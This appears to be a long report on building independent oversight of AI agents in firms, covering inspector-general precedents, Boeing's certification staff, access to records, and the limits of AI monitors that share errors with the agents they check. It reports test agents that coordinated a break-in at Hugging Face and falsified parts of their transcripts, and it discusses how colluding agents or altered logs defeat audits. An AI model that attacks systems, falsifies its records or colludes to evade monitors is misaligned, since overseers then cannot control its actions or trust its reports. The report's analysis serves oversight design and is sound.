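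Friendships between overseers and managers are harder to regulate. In 2008 Harold Geisel, then acting IG at the State Department, emailed the department's under secretary for management to ask whether he should call off an inspection or an audit in Iraq. Geisel had known the under secretary for more than 30 years, but told Congress he could not say they were friends. He once withdrew for about three weeks from an investigation involving the under secretary, and said their acquaintance caused no problems in his work. POGO reported that several whistleblowers had come to it because they believed managers had captured the IG's office. Their belief does not prove that Geisel protected anyone, but it deprived his office of the kind of tips that GAO fears acting IGs will lose.

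An overseer may also get close to managers because she needs their help. Mary Kendall, who ran the IG's office at the Interior Department for several years, said that a better relationship with managers had put her office in a stronger position to investigate. Republican staff on a House committee accused her of softening a critical draft and noted that she wanted the permanent job. They belonged to the party opposed to the administration, so their account calls for some caution. Both sides could be partly right, because good relations can bring an overseer more information and also make her more reluctant to use it.

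### Boeing's certification staff

Boeing's certification staff are probably the closest comparison for an AI developer's overseers, because they work for the company whose products they judge. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, lets some Boeing employees inspect aircraft and approve designs on its behalf. The law requires them to act independently of Boeing when they do this work, but Boeing pays them.

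In 2020 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $1.25 million over the treatment of these staff. It alleged that managers had harassed them to make them inspect aircraft faster and had threatened to replace them. The FAA also said Boeing had refused to interview a "highly qualified" unit manager for a promotion because that manager had reported undue pressure (Claims Journal, *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers*, 2020).

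Boeing reorganised the unit in 2021 to separate its administration from the design engineers and business divisions. An expert panel ordered by Congress then examined the results, interviewing more than 250 Boeing and FAA employees. Its 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, concluded that the change had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to help decide furloughs. Some staff said their assignments had changed without their asking after they raised concerns.

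The panel also found that the new reporting lines existed partly "on paper". Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. A company supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career could also take part in the annual assessment of her certification work. The panel recommended that Boeing and the FAA consider removing these supervisors from the assessment. In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

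These findings show how retaliation could happen, but not how often it did. The panel relied mainly on interviews and surveys, and some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. Boeing gave the panel no figures to show that its reforms were working.

A later case suggests that the pressure continued after the reorganisation. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA said that a member of the certification unit had found a problem with a 737 MAX, and that a Boeing employee outside the unit then pressed the member to approve the aircraft so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

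The panel calculated that Boeing's product safety measure made up only about 4 per cent of executives' annual incentive award for 2022. Protecting an overseer's pay is therefore not enough, because the managers around her may still earn more by getting their way. In the accounts department, the firm could subtract the cost of double payments from the savings that determine the manager's bonus. It should subtract less for faults that his own team reports, or he will have a new reason to hide them.

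### Bonuses and shares for overseers of agents

An overseer of AI agents should not receive a bonus that depends on how many agents the firm deploys, how much money they save or whether a launch is on time. The simplest arrangement is a fixed salary. The law similarly bars inspectors general from taking cash bonuses. The salary must compete with the total pay of product engineers, or the firm will lose its best overseers to the teams they review. The Boeing panel heard that experienced certification staff were leaving faster than the company could replace them.

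Technology firms often use company shares as a large part of pay, and these can either discourage an overseer from reporting problems or make her more cautious. An overseer with shares worth $600,000 would lose $30,000 if her report stopped the firm's main agent and the share price fell by 5 per cent. A scandal might cost her much more, which can encourage caution, but only if the harm hurts the company and comes to light before she sells. If the agent wrongly refuses refunds to customers who never complain, the share price may even rise.

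A firm could pay its overseers in cash instead of shares. New overseers who already own shares could sell them on a fixed schedule, so that they can't time a sale around a finding. A start-up may not have enough cash to pay every overseer this way. It could at least avoid giving them new shares that become theirs only after a product launch or a sale of the company, and it could tell the board committee what shares they hold.

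### Budgets and computing time

An oversight budget can shrink in effect without anyone cutting it. If a firm has two analysts for ten agents and then deploys 40, each agent gets a quarter of the attention it did before. The board committee could tie the budget to the number of agents or to what the firm spends on them, with a minimum that does not fall in a bad year. A formula will sometimes set the wrong budget, because one agent that pays suppliers may need more checking than 20 that summarise meetings. The committee should therefore review the formula each year and hear the overseer's budget request directly from her, before the finance chief can trim it.

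Computing time needs the same protection. To find out whether an update has stopped the double payments, the overseer may want to run 100,000 old invoices through a test copy of the agent. If the product team controls the computers, it can schedule her test for the week after the launch without refusing her request, and her results will arrive too late to affect the decision. The firm should reserve some capacity for oversight and let product teams borrow it when the overseers do not need it. A single delay may be an honest scheduling problem, but a monthly list of her delayed requests would help the committee to spot a pattern.

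### The next job and the daily relationship

Rotating staff between oversight and product teams has benefits for a firm that uses AI agents. People who have built agents know where to look for faults, and few good engineers want to give up building things for the rest of their careers. A permanent ban on moving to the product side would probably leave the oversight office with weaker recruits.

A waiting period is a better compromise. An overseer could join a team she has never reviewed without delay, but would have to wait a year or two before joining one whose agent she has recently examined. If she discusses a job with a team, she should tell the committee and hand over her reviews of that team's agents until the talks end. The firm can make the wait easier by offering promotion within the oversight office, with pay that matches equivalent engineering jobs. In a small company with only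 one product, every move would be to a team she has reviewed. The company could pay her for a few months between the two jobs and ask an outsider to repeat her last review.

No rule can stop an overseer from liking the people she works with, and a firm should not want her to avoid them. Assigning two people to each important review makes it harder for one friendship to decide the result, and replacing only one of them each year preserves some knowledge of the department. The overseer should have a standing right to attend the accounts team's weekly meeting. If her place depends on the manager's goodwill, she risks losing it each time she reports a double payment.

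## Access to records, systems and people

An overseer who needs the accounts manager's goodwill to attend a meeting probably also needs it to read the payment logs. Her charter can give her the right to see all records, but that may not be enough to secure access. US law gave federal inspectors general this right, yet the Justice Department withheld some records from its own inspector general, and Congress did not end the dispute until 2016.

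### The Justice Department and its inspector general

According to POGO's *IG Independence Protected by Passage of Empowerment Act*, the department and other agencies started vetting sensitive documents in 2010 and blacking out parts of them before giving them to IGs, which slowed the IGs' work.

The department based its argument on three other laws. The Federal Wiretap Act restricts who may see intercepted communications, Rule 6(e) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure keeps grand jury proceedings secret, and section 626 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act protects credit records that the FBI obtains for counterintelligence. The question was whether an IG's right to "all" records overrode these narrower rules, which Congress had written for other purposes.

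In July 2015 the Department of Justice's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the department's inspector general (IG) was not entitled to all of its records (Department of Justice, 2015). *The Obama Administration's Defiance of Inspectors General*, a critical paper by von Spakovsky and Seibler for the conservative Heritage Foundation, puts the delay before the opinion at 14 months. Under the opinion, the department could still share wiretap and grand jury material with the IG for reviews closely tied to its criminal law enforcement, but not where there was an "attenuated or no connection" (quoted from a passage reprinted by the blog emptywheel).

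A department employee had to judge how close the connection was. In *Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight*, Horowitz (2015), the department's IG, objected that he had lost "independent access". He might still receive most of what he wanted, but he would have to ask, wait, and show the people under review what he was looking for. The council of federal IGs, CIGIE (2015), also protested to Congress.

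Congress first used a spending law to bar the department from relying on the three secrecy laws to deny or delay the IG's access. In April 2016 the Department of Justice (2016) accepted that it "may (and must)" disregard them, but only until the financial year ended that September. The *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016* fixed the problem permanently in December. It gives IGs timely access to all relevant material available to their agency "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The only exceptions are laws that expressly refer to the IG and limit the IG's access, so an agency that refuses access must now identify such a law. Previously, the IG had to show that Congress meant to override each secrecy rule.

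*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian on All Means All* pointed out that the Attorney General had already been able since 1988 to prohibit the Justice Department's inspector general from carrying out audits that would require certain sensitive information. This power is considerable, but an Attorney General who uses it is plainly responsible for blocking the audit.

### Who settles a dispute over access

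The department prevailed for a while because its own lawyers interpreted the law and it kept the records in the meantime. In a firm, interpreting the rules would probably fall to the general counsel, who also has to defend the firm. It would be better for the chair of the board committee to decide disputes over access within two working days, with an outside lawyer's advice if necessary.

The charter should also let the overseer read disputed records until the chair decides on access, unless reading them could cause serious harm. If the firm withholds the records in the meantime, the accounts manager benefits from prolonging the dispute. Letting the overseer read them gives a manager with a real objection a reason to get it heard quickly.

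As in the 2016 act, an exception should limit the overseer's access only if it names the oversight office. A general policy that payroll data is confidential would then not prevent her from seeing it. Anyone who refuses her request should give a signed, written reason, and the committee should see every refusal and how long she waited for the records she received.

### What an overseer of agents needs to obtain

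A right to "all records" is also of little use to an overseer who does not know which records exist. To oversee AI agents, she needs at least six kinds of records, plus interviews. Suppose she wants to find out why the double payments have become more frequent since March. Each source in the table gives her information that she could not get from the others.

| What she obtains | What she learns about the double payments | Why she needs it |
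|---|---|---|
| Inventory of agents and their owners | The purchasing team has its own agent, which chases late bills, and its owner left the firm in May | She cannot ask for the logs of an agent she has never heard of |
| Permissions and credentials (the keys that let an agent into other systems) | The payment agent can also change a supplier's bank details, although it never has | Logs show what an agent has done, not what it could do |
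| Action logs | The agent paid 96 bills twice yesterday | She can count the payments and add up the money |
| Messages between agents | The purchasing agent resends late bills in a second format and marks them urgent | Each agent's own work looks normal |
| Changes to instructions | On 3 March somebody deleted a rule that held matching amounts for review | She can find out who changed the agent, and when |
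| Incident records | In April a supplier returned a duplicate payment, and a clerk closed the case as the supplier's mistake | She can tell when the firm first had a warning |
| Interviews with staff | The clerk says the manager wanted the backlog cleared by the end of the quarter | Nobody wrote the reason down |

If she had only the action logs, she would report that the agent pays some bills twice, and an engineer would improve its invoice matching. The firm would still have a purchasing agent without an owner, a payment agent that could send a supplier's money to the wrong account, and a manager who can remove a safeguard without telling anybody.

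The overseer should be able to search the live logs herself. If the accounts team prepares an extract for her, it learns what she is investigating and can leave out a week that reflects badly on it. She can check that the logs are complete by comparing them with the bank's statements, which the accounts team doesn't produce, but she also has to consider whether someone or something could have altered the logs. For credentials, she needs a list of what each key gives access to and who issued it, not the keys themselves.

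A firm that buys its agents has to secure some of this access in the supplier's contract. The supplier knows when it updated the model, and it may hold the only detailed record of the steps an agent took before each payment. The contract should state how long the supplier keeps those records, because a duplicate payment may go unnoticed until the company that received it closes its books for the year.

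### What investigators could not see in the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine what the agents had done. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page account and the researchers published a 91-page analysis.

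METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared place to leave messages. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, which would have left no messages to monitor. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of tasks. Nine of 30 agents that the researchers picked at random had at some point taken on work that came from it, directly or through others. Someone who read only one of those nine transcripts might have noticed an odd task but could easily have missed the size of the project behind it.

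The researchers had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They had to reconstruct the times of the messages, which suggests that nobody had been keeping them as a record. Some activity was missing from the data, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. They also could not explain why many agents stopped early on 12 July, but might have been able to with a log of who or what ended each agent's run, and why.

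Even the agents' names confused the researchers, who took one recurring label for a phase of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The agents had chosen their own names, so an ordinary inventory would have helped only if it linked those names to the firm's records.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It invited the researchers back twice after they questioned how it had assembled the data and pointed out gaps, and it then gave them a fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but the researchers depended on its willingness. An internal overseer should have a right to return for more data, because she often can't tell what is missing until she has studied the first batch.

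OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and its plans for preventing a repeat. The researchers could not question the model most involved, and OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to that model too. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another argued that the report could not be independent when OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite the researchers again.

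METR partly concedes the second point. It took no payment, although it used free computing credits worth about $400,000. It stands by its conclusions, but says it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement calls when drafting and redacting. The admission makes the report more trustworthy in one respect, but it also shows that reviewers who need an invitation can feel pressure without being threatened.

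METR had already called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would lead or at least review those investigations. A regular log could also help an internal overseer notice that several small incidents have the same cause before a large one occurs.

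### Outsiders inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since the break-in, both companies have agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six METR staff get laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to speak to them as they would to colleagues. It compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, although METR is there by agreement and lacks those examiners' legal powers.

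OpenAI announced its arrangements with four organisations in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce, a non-profit research lab and one of the four, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research, another of the four, is sending six people for four months under "scoped rules of access", according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

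| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evaluators may see | Roughly what the company's own risk teams see | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, privileged material and model designs | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
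| Main limit on publishing | The company has no veto, and METR may say whether a redaction was justified | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also approves individual staff and can ask evaluators to delay publication. METR, the only organisation working with both companies, will set its own priorities at OpenAI within a single large training run.

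The ban on publishing results about internal models matters because the model most involved in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one. However, Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there too. The rule on staff conversations is easier to defend, since one engineer's remark may be mistaken, but it lets the company block evidence that an evaluator may be unable to get elsewhere. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

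In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's promise. He also thinks the fourth organisation, Goodfire, is doing work that looks much like contract work, because the main audience for that work is OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo argues for wider access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Evaluators used to test a model shortly before its release, which is too late to catch problems that arise in training or internal use. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can judge by testing the model alone. Apollo would benefit from more demand for embedded evaluators, but the July break-in supports its argument, since the agents involved were still in internal tests.

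Reviewers with close access to a firm have already disagreed with it publicly. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, starting in August, and interviewed employees about fifteen times. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

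However, readers cannot check all of METR's work. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that review, a much broader right than the one it described in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's redactions to a companion report on the speed of its research removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A British House of Commons committee then asked about the redactions. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf to supply the missing material because it could help other developers, but she accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

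Commercial secrecy is a weak reason to keep information from a firm's own directors, though a fair one to keep it from competitors. A firm can therefore let its overseer see a great deal while restricting what she may publish. If the firm publishes a shortened version of one of her reports, she should be free to say whether the cuts changed its meaning.

### Tiered, supervised and time-limited access

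Some records are so dangerous or private that even an internal team should not have constant access to all of them. In their paper on internal audit, Gomez and colleagues suggest access that is tiered, supervised or limited in time, so that a company does not have to choose between giving full access and giving none.

Under tiered access, what an overseer can read depends on how sensitive the material is. Every analyst in the oversight office might read the payment agent's action logs, while only the head and her deputy could read staff messages or the supplier's confidential documents about the model. Every record should be open to at least one overseer. If the most sensitive tier is closed to all of them, managers have an incentive to file embarrassing material there.

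Supervised access means that someone from the company is present while the auditor works. For example, an engineer might sit with the auditor while she examines the model's design on a secure computer, to make sure she doesn't take any information away. This suits occasional access to valuable secrets, but not payment logs, because the engineer would see every search and his colleagues might soon learn which dates she was investigating.

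A time limit closes access when a review ends, which reduces the harm if someone steals an analyst's password and stops an office from accumulating permissions it no longer needs. But an agent's behaviour can change after any update, so access to basic logs should be permanent. The overseer could receive access to more sensitive records for 30 days at a time. The committee's chair should approve extensions, since a manager could otherwise end a review by letting access expire.

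### Security, privacy and legal privilege

An oversight office that can read every agent's records is an attractive target for thieves. METR had two security incidents in 2026, which it described as near-misses (METR, 2026). In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an opening METR had accidentally left. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, and it has since spent more on security.

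The firm should handle most of this risk with precautions rather than by reducing the overseer's access. Her account should let her read records but not make payments or change an agent, so that anyone who stole it couldn't do those things. The firm should log her searches, and internal audit could check them for misuse without telling the accounts manager what she looked for. The security chief should be able to insist that she use a locked-down laptop, but should have to ask the committee's chair to keep her out of a system.

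Employees also object to the overseer's access because an agent's records may include a colleague's sick note, a customer's home address or a private complaint typed into a chat window. Data protection law in Europe covers the overseer's copies as well as the originals. Staff may also stop using the firm's systems for frank discussion if they expect her to read everything, and she would then learn less. For most reviews, she could work with names hidden and reveal one only when she traces a fault to a particular person. Before an interview, she should tell the employee what she will write down and who will read it.

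Lawyers' files are the hardest records to open to an overseer. If the firm has asked for advice on whether it must refund customers, that advice may be privileged, and passing it to an outside evaluator could weaken the firm's right to keep it secret in court. But in US law the privilege does not cover the underlying facts. The general counsel could reasonably withhold a memo about the double payments, but attaching the payment log to an email would not make the log privileged. The overseer should be able to get the log from the accounts system without asking the general counsel.

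## Using AI systems to oversee AI agents

An overseer who has obtained the payment log still has to read it. The agent in the invented accounts department handles 9,600 invoices a day, and agents with more open-ended work leave much longer records. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe one test of research agents that produced almost 13 million tokens, the chunks of text that AI models read and write. One person would need about 650 hours to read that much text, which is nearly ten million words. Overseers therefore use AI systems to read logs. As a result, an oversight office can have its own budget, a head with job security and direct access to the board, and still rely on an AI checker that makes the same mistakes as the agent.

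### How well AI systems review logs

The three people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had AI agents do most of the reading. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the message board used by the agents under investigation held about 1.2 million file fragments. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the team's limit on AI use had to rise from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to study OpenAI's own agents. METR warned that this model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and said the investigation was "not robust" to the possibility that the reviewing agents were deceptive.

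*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that AI monitors, often built from a developer's own internal models, have become the main way AI developers oversee the agents they use internally.

AI reviewers can be good at detecting misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson tested several models on agent transcripts that people had labelled for misbehaviour. When the strongest models wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the innocent transcripts, they caught nearly all the cases of cheating on a task and about 80 per cent of those in which an agent hid its abilities. Trying to catch more produced more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are very useful for estimating how common a problem is, but not yet for work in which almost every case matters.

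False alarms add up quickly in a large log. If a checker did equally well on the accounts department's payments, it would catch 77 of the 96 double payments each day and also flag about 475 correct ones. Somebody would have to look at all 552 to block each double payment the checker caught, though a sample would be enough for an overseer who only needs a monthly count.

The tools bring practical problems too. Two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts, although Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have worked. A model that a firm relies on for reviews could also start refusing after an update. Using AI to analyse a transcript also involves many choices, such as which model to use and which behaviours to look for, and Pilditch and colleagues warn that this makes the results harder to reproduce. Their software links each AI-written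 label to the passage it describes, so that a reviewer can check it. An overseer should require such links and keep a record of the model and instructions behind each finding.

### Three grades of independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 on three separate scales, whereas audit rules usually treat independence as something an auditor either has or lacks. The scales cover who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor's AI shares with the agent, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence unnoticed.

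| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the agent | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent, which writes its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the same model version | The firm or the AI provider, which controls the logs |
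| 2 | A separate organisation that the firm hires and pays | At most a cloud service | A provider that invents a record before anyone commits to it |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays an auditor who has enforceable access | No AI component, and the auditor gets the data by a separate route | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produces the records |

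The lowest of the three grades becomes the grade of the whole audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that anyone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to defeat only one of the three protections. A regulator's auditor who runs the agent's own model on the agent's account of events therefore gets a 0. If a supplier won't disclose which model its checker uses, the checker can score no more than 1 for shared components, since products with different names may run on the same model. The scheme also requires a named person to sign the audit opinion and have authority to withhold it.

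Suppose the overseer in accounts uses a second agent to read the payment log. This agent is built on the same model and tools as the first, and the firm's administrators can edit the log. Her audit scores 1 for control, 0 for shared components and 1 for evidence, so its grade is 0, and better protection from dismissal would not raise it.

The scale for control is crude when applied to a firm's own staff, because it has no grade between a team in the same reporting line and a separate organisation, where an office that answers to the board would belong. The overall grade also loses information because it is just the lowest of the three grades. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, an internal team with a grade of 1 for control and 3 on the other two scales finds and reports at least 51.6 per cent of each kind of fault they consider. An outside firm with 2 on all three scales has a higher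 overall grade, but its minimum is 45.8 per cent. A board that reads only the overall grade would choose the worse audit, so it should see all three grades.

### Why a second check may add little

The payment agent and its checker could suffer a common-cause failure if both run on the same model. For example, the model might be poor at matching scanned bills to their electronic versions, so both the agent and the checker would treat two versions of one bill as separate documents.

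Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow their treatment of this problem from reliability engineering. Let γ be the chance that a common cause makes both systems miss a duplicate bill. In the remaining cases, which have a probability of 1 − γ, each system misses the duplicate with probability q, independently of the other. The chance that one particular system misses it is:

p = γ + (1 − γ)q

Both miss it if the common cause occurs, or if it does not and each happens to miss it separately:

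chance both miss = γ + (1 − γ)q²

If γ = 0.2 and q = 0.1, each system misses 28 per cent of the duplicates (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), and both miss the same 20.8 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01). If each still missed 28 per cent but their errors were independent, both would miss 7.8 per cent (0.28 × 0.28). With the common cause, the checker catches only about a quarter of the duplicates that the agent misses, whereas an independent checker would catch 72 per cent.

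Adding more checkers of the same kind hardly helps. A third system reduces the share that all of them miss from 20.8 to 20.08 per cent, and further copies can never bring it below 20 per cent, because the common cause makes every copy fail at once.

In practice, γ is hard to observe directly. Researchers more often measure the correlation ρ between two systems' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both systems always fail on the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the general formula for two systems with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

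chance both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. In the example, ρ is about 0.64, which gives 0.078 + 0.64 × 0.2016, or 20.8 per cent again.

Systems can also fail together without sharing any component, because some cases are hard for all of them. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Removing every shared component may therefore not eliminate the correlation between systems' failures.

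### The 5.9 per cent estimate

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their model to an agent that matches invoices, much like the one in the accounts department. Internal audit checks it with a second agent from the same model family and relies on the provider's logs. In the model, this audit finds and reports 5.9 per cent of the duplicate invoices that the first agent missed.

The figure assumes that each agent misses 10 per cent of faults, that common causes account for 90 per cent of those misses, and that the audit team reports 60 per cent of what the second agent finds. The first two assumptions give γ = 0.09 and a q of about 0.011, so the second agent catches 9.9 per cent of what the first one missed. The team reports 60 per cent of those catches, or 5.9 per cent of the first agent's misses. The same figure applies when misleading text in a supplier's note makes the agent suppress a warning. The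 audit finds nothing if an operator rewrites the log afterwards or if the two agents secretly cooperate, because the model assumes that nobody can detect either from logs the provider can alter.

This figure comes from the model, not from measurements of any audit. With other plausible values for the common-cause share and the reporting rate, it ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent. It also excludes anything the human auditors find themselves, so a team that tests payments by hand could do much better. Ghanem and Al-Bander say nobody should quote their figures as expected detection rates for a real system.

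Measurements suggest that using a checker from another vendor helps much less than the model implies. The model sets the common-cause share at 90 per cent for a checker that shares the agent's AI model and tools, and at 46 per cent for one from another vendor, which raises the checker's catch rate from 9.9 to 50.9 per cent. The 46 per cent comes from a real panel of AI judges. The 90 per cent is an assumption, which may be reasonable for two copies of one AI model.

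### How often AI models make the same mistakes

When two models both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, they often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that this happened about 60 per cent of the time among 71 models on one set of questions, while random guessing would have produced 33 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so better models will not necessarily be more independent checkers. A model used as a judge also overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those related to it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models used as judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

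The panel behind the 46 per cent figure comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

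A firm could not get the equivalent of more than about 2.6 independent votes by adding more such judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for nine independent judges of similar accuracy. Pairs of judges from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, only slightly higher than the 0.39 for pairs from different families.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on whether factual claims were true, reading both the models' answers and their internal activity. With one method of reading internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

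A correlation between pairs of checkers cannot show how often the whole group fails together (γ). Taiko Toeda replicated Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations and pointed out that their pairwise figure is compatible with a γ of anywhere between zero and 4.6 per cent. If γ were zero, adding checkers would keep helping. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) provides some direct evidence. All 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 per cent, compared with the roughly 2.3 per cent predicted from pairwise correlations. Seventeen cases are too few for a precise estimate, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure. Still, there seem to be some problems that every model a firm could buy would get wrong.

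None of these experiments measured whether an agent and the AI that reads its log miss the same faults. The correlation between models' errors also varies a lot with the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77. The experiments make it unsafe to assume that models from different companies make independent errors, but an overseer would have to test her own firm's invoices to find out how often the agent and its AI reviewer miss the same faults.

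### Choosing a different kind of checker

A checker from another model family is still worth considering if it is accurate enough. Suppose the agent and a checker from the same family each miss 20 per cent of the duplicates, with a correlation of 0.36 between their misses. Both then miss the same 9.8 per cent of duplicates. A checker from another family with the same miss rate and a correlation of 0.26 would reduce this to 8.2 per cent. But if the new checker missed 27 per cent, with the correlation still at 0.26, the share missed by both would be 10.0 per cent. The firm would then have paid a second supplier and shown it the payment logs without catching any more duplicates.

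To find out which checker is better, the overseer can run each one on old invoices whose correct treatment she already knows and count the duplicates that both the checker and the agent miss. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes a similar comparison for doctors and medical AI. It notes that someone must first determine the correct answer for each case, and that frequent updates make the comparison hard to keep current.

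Changing the judges' instructions is cheaper than using a different model, but it is a poor substitute. When Kohli reworded the judges' task and reversed the order of the possible answers, the panel still had the equivalent of about 2.2 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced this to 1.9.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, so sending every disagreement to a person might give better results. However, Kohli's nine judges disagreed on 68 per cent of the items, so a person would have had to review most of them.

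A short program that compares supplier, amount and date may be better than another AI model at catching double payments. It shares no learned weaknesses with the agent, and anyone can rerun it and get the same result. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, such a program catches every duplicate invoice. It can still inherit errors if it reads the invoices through the same software as the agent, and it finds only what someone wrote it to find. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compared an AI judge with a monitor that does not use a language model. The monitor caught every case in which an agent's working information had become corrupted. The judge caught only 18 per cent of those cases, but it caught every case in which an agent had drifted from its goal. Using the monitor and the judge together is more useful than using two AI judges would be.

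### Having people repeat key checks

Similarly, people are useful because their mistakes tend to differ from those of AI models. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to identify fake legal evidence among 999 images. The correlation between any two models' results was 0.66 to 0.84, but between people and any one model it was only 0.26 to 0.34.

Human errors are only partly independent of AI errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and models tended to err together on forecasting questions, quite strongly in one set. People may also have little to correct. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9 per cent of the items.

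A person should repeat an AI's check before seeing its answer. Shi, Christ and colleagues (*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and found that those with AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy improved.

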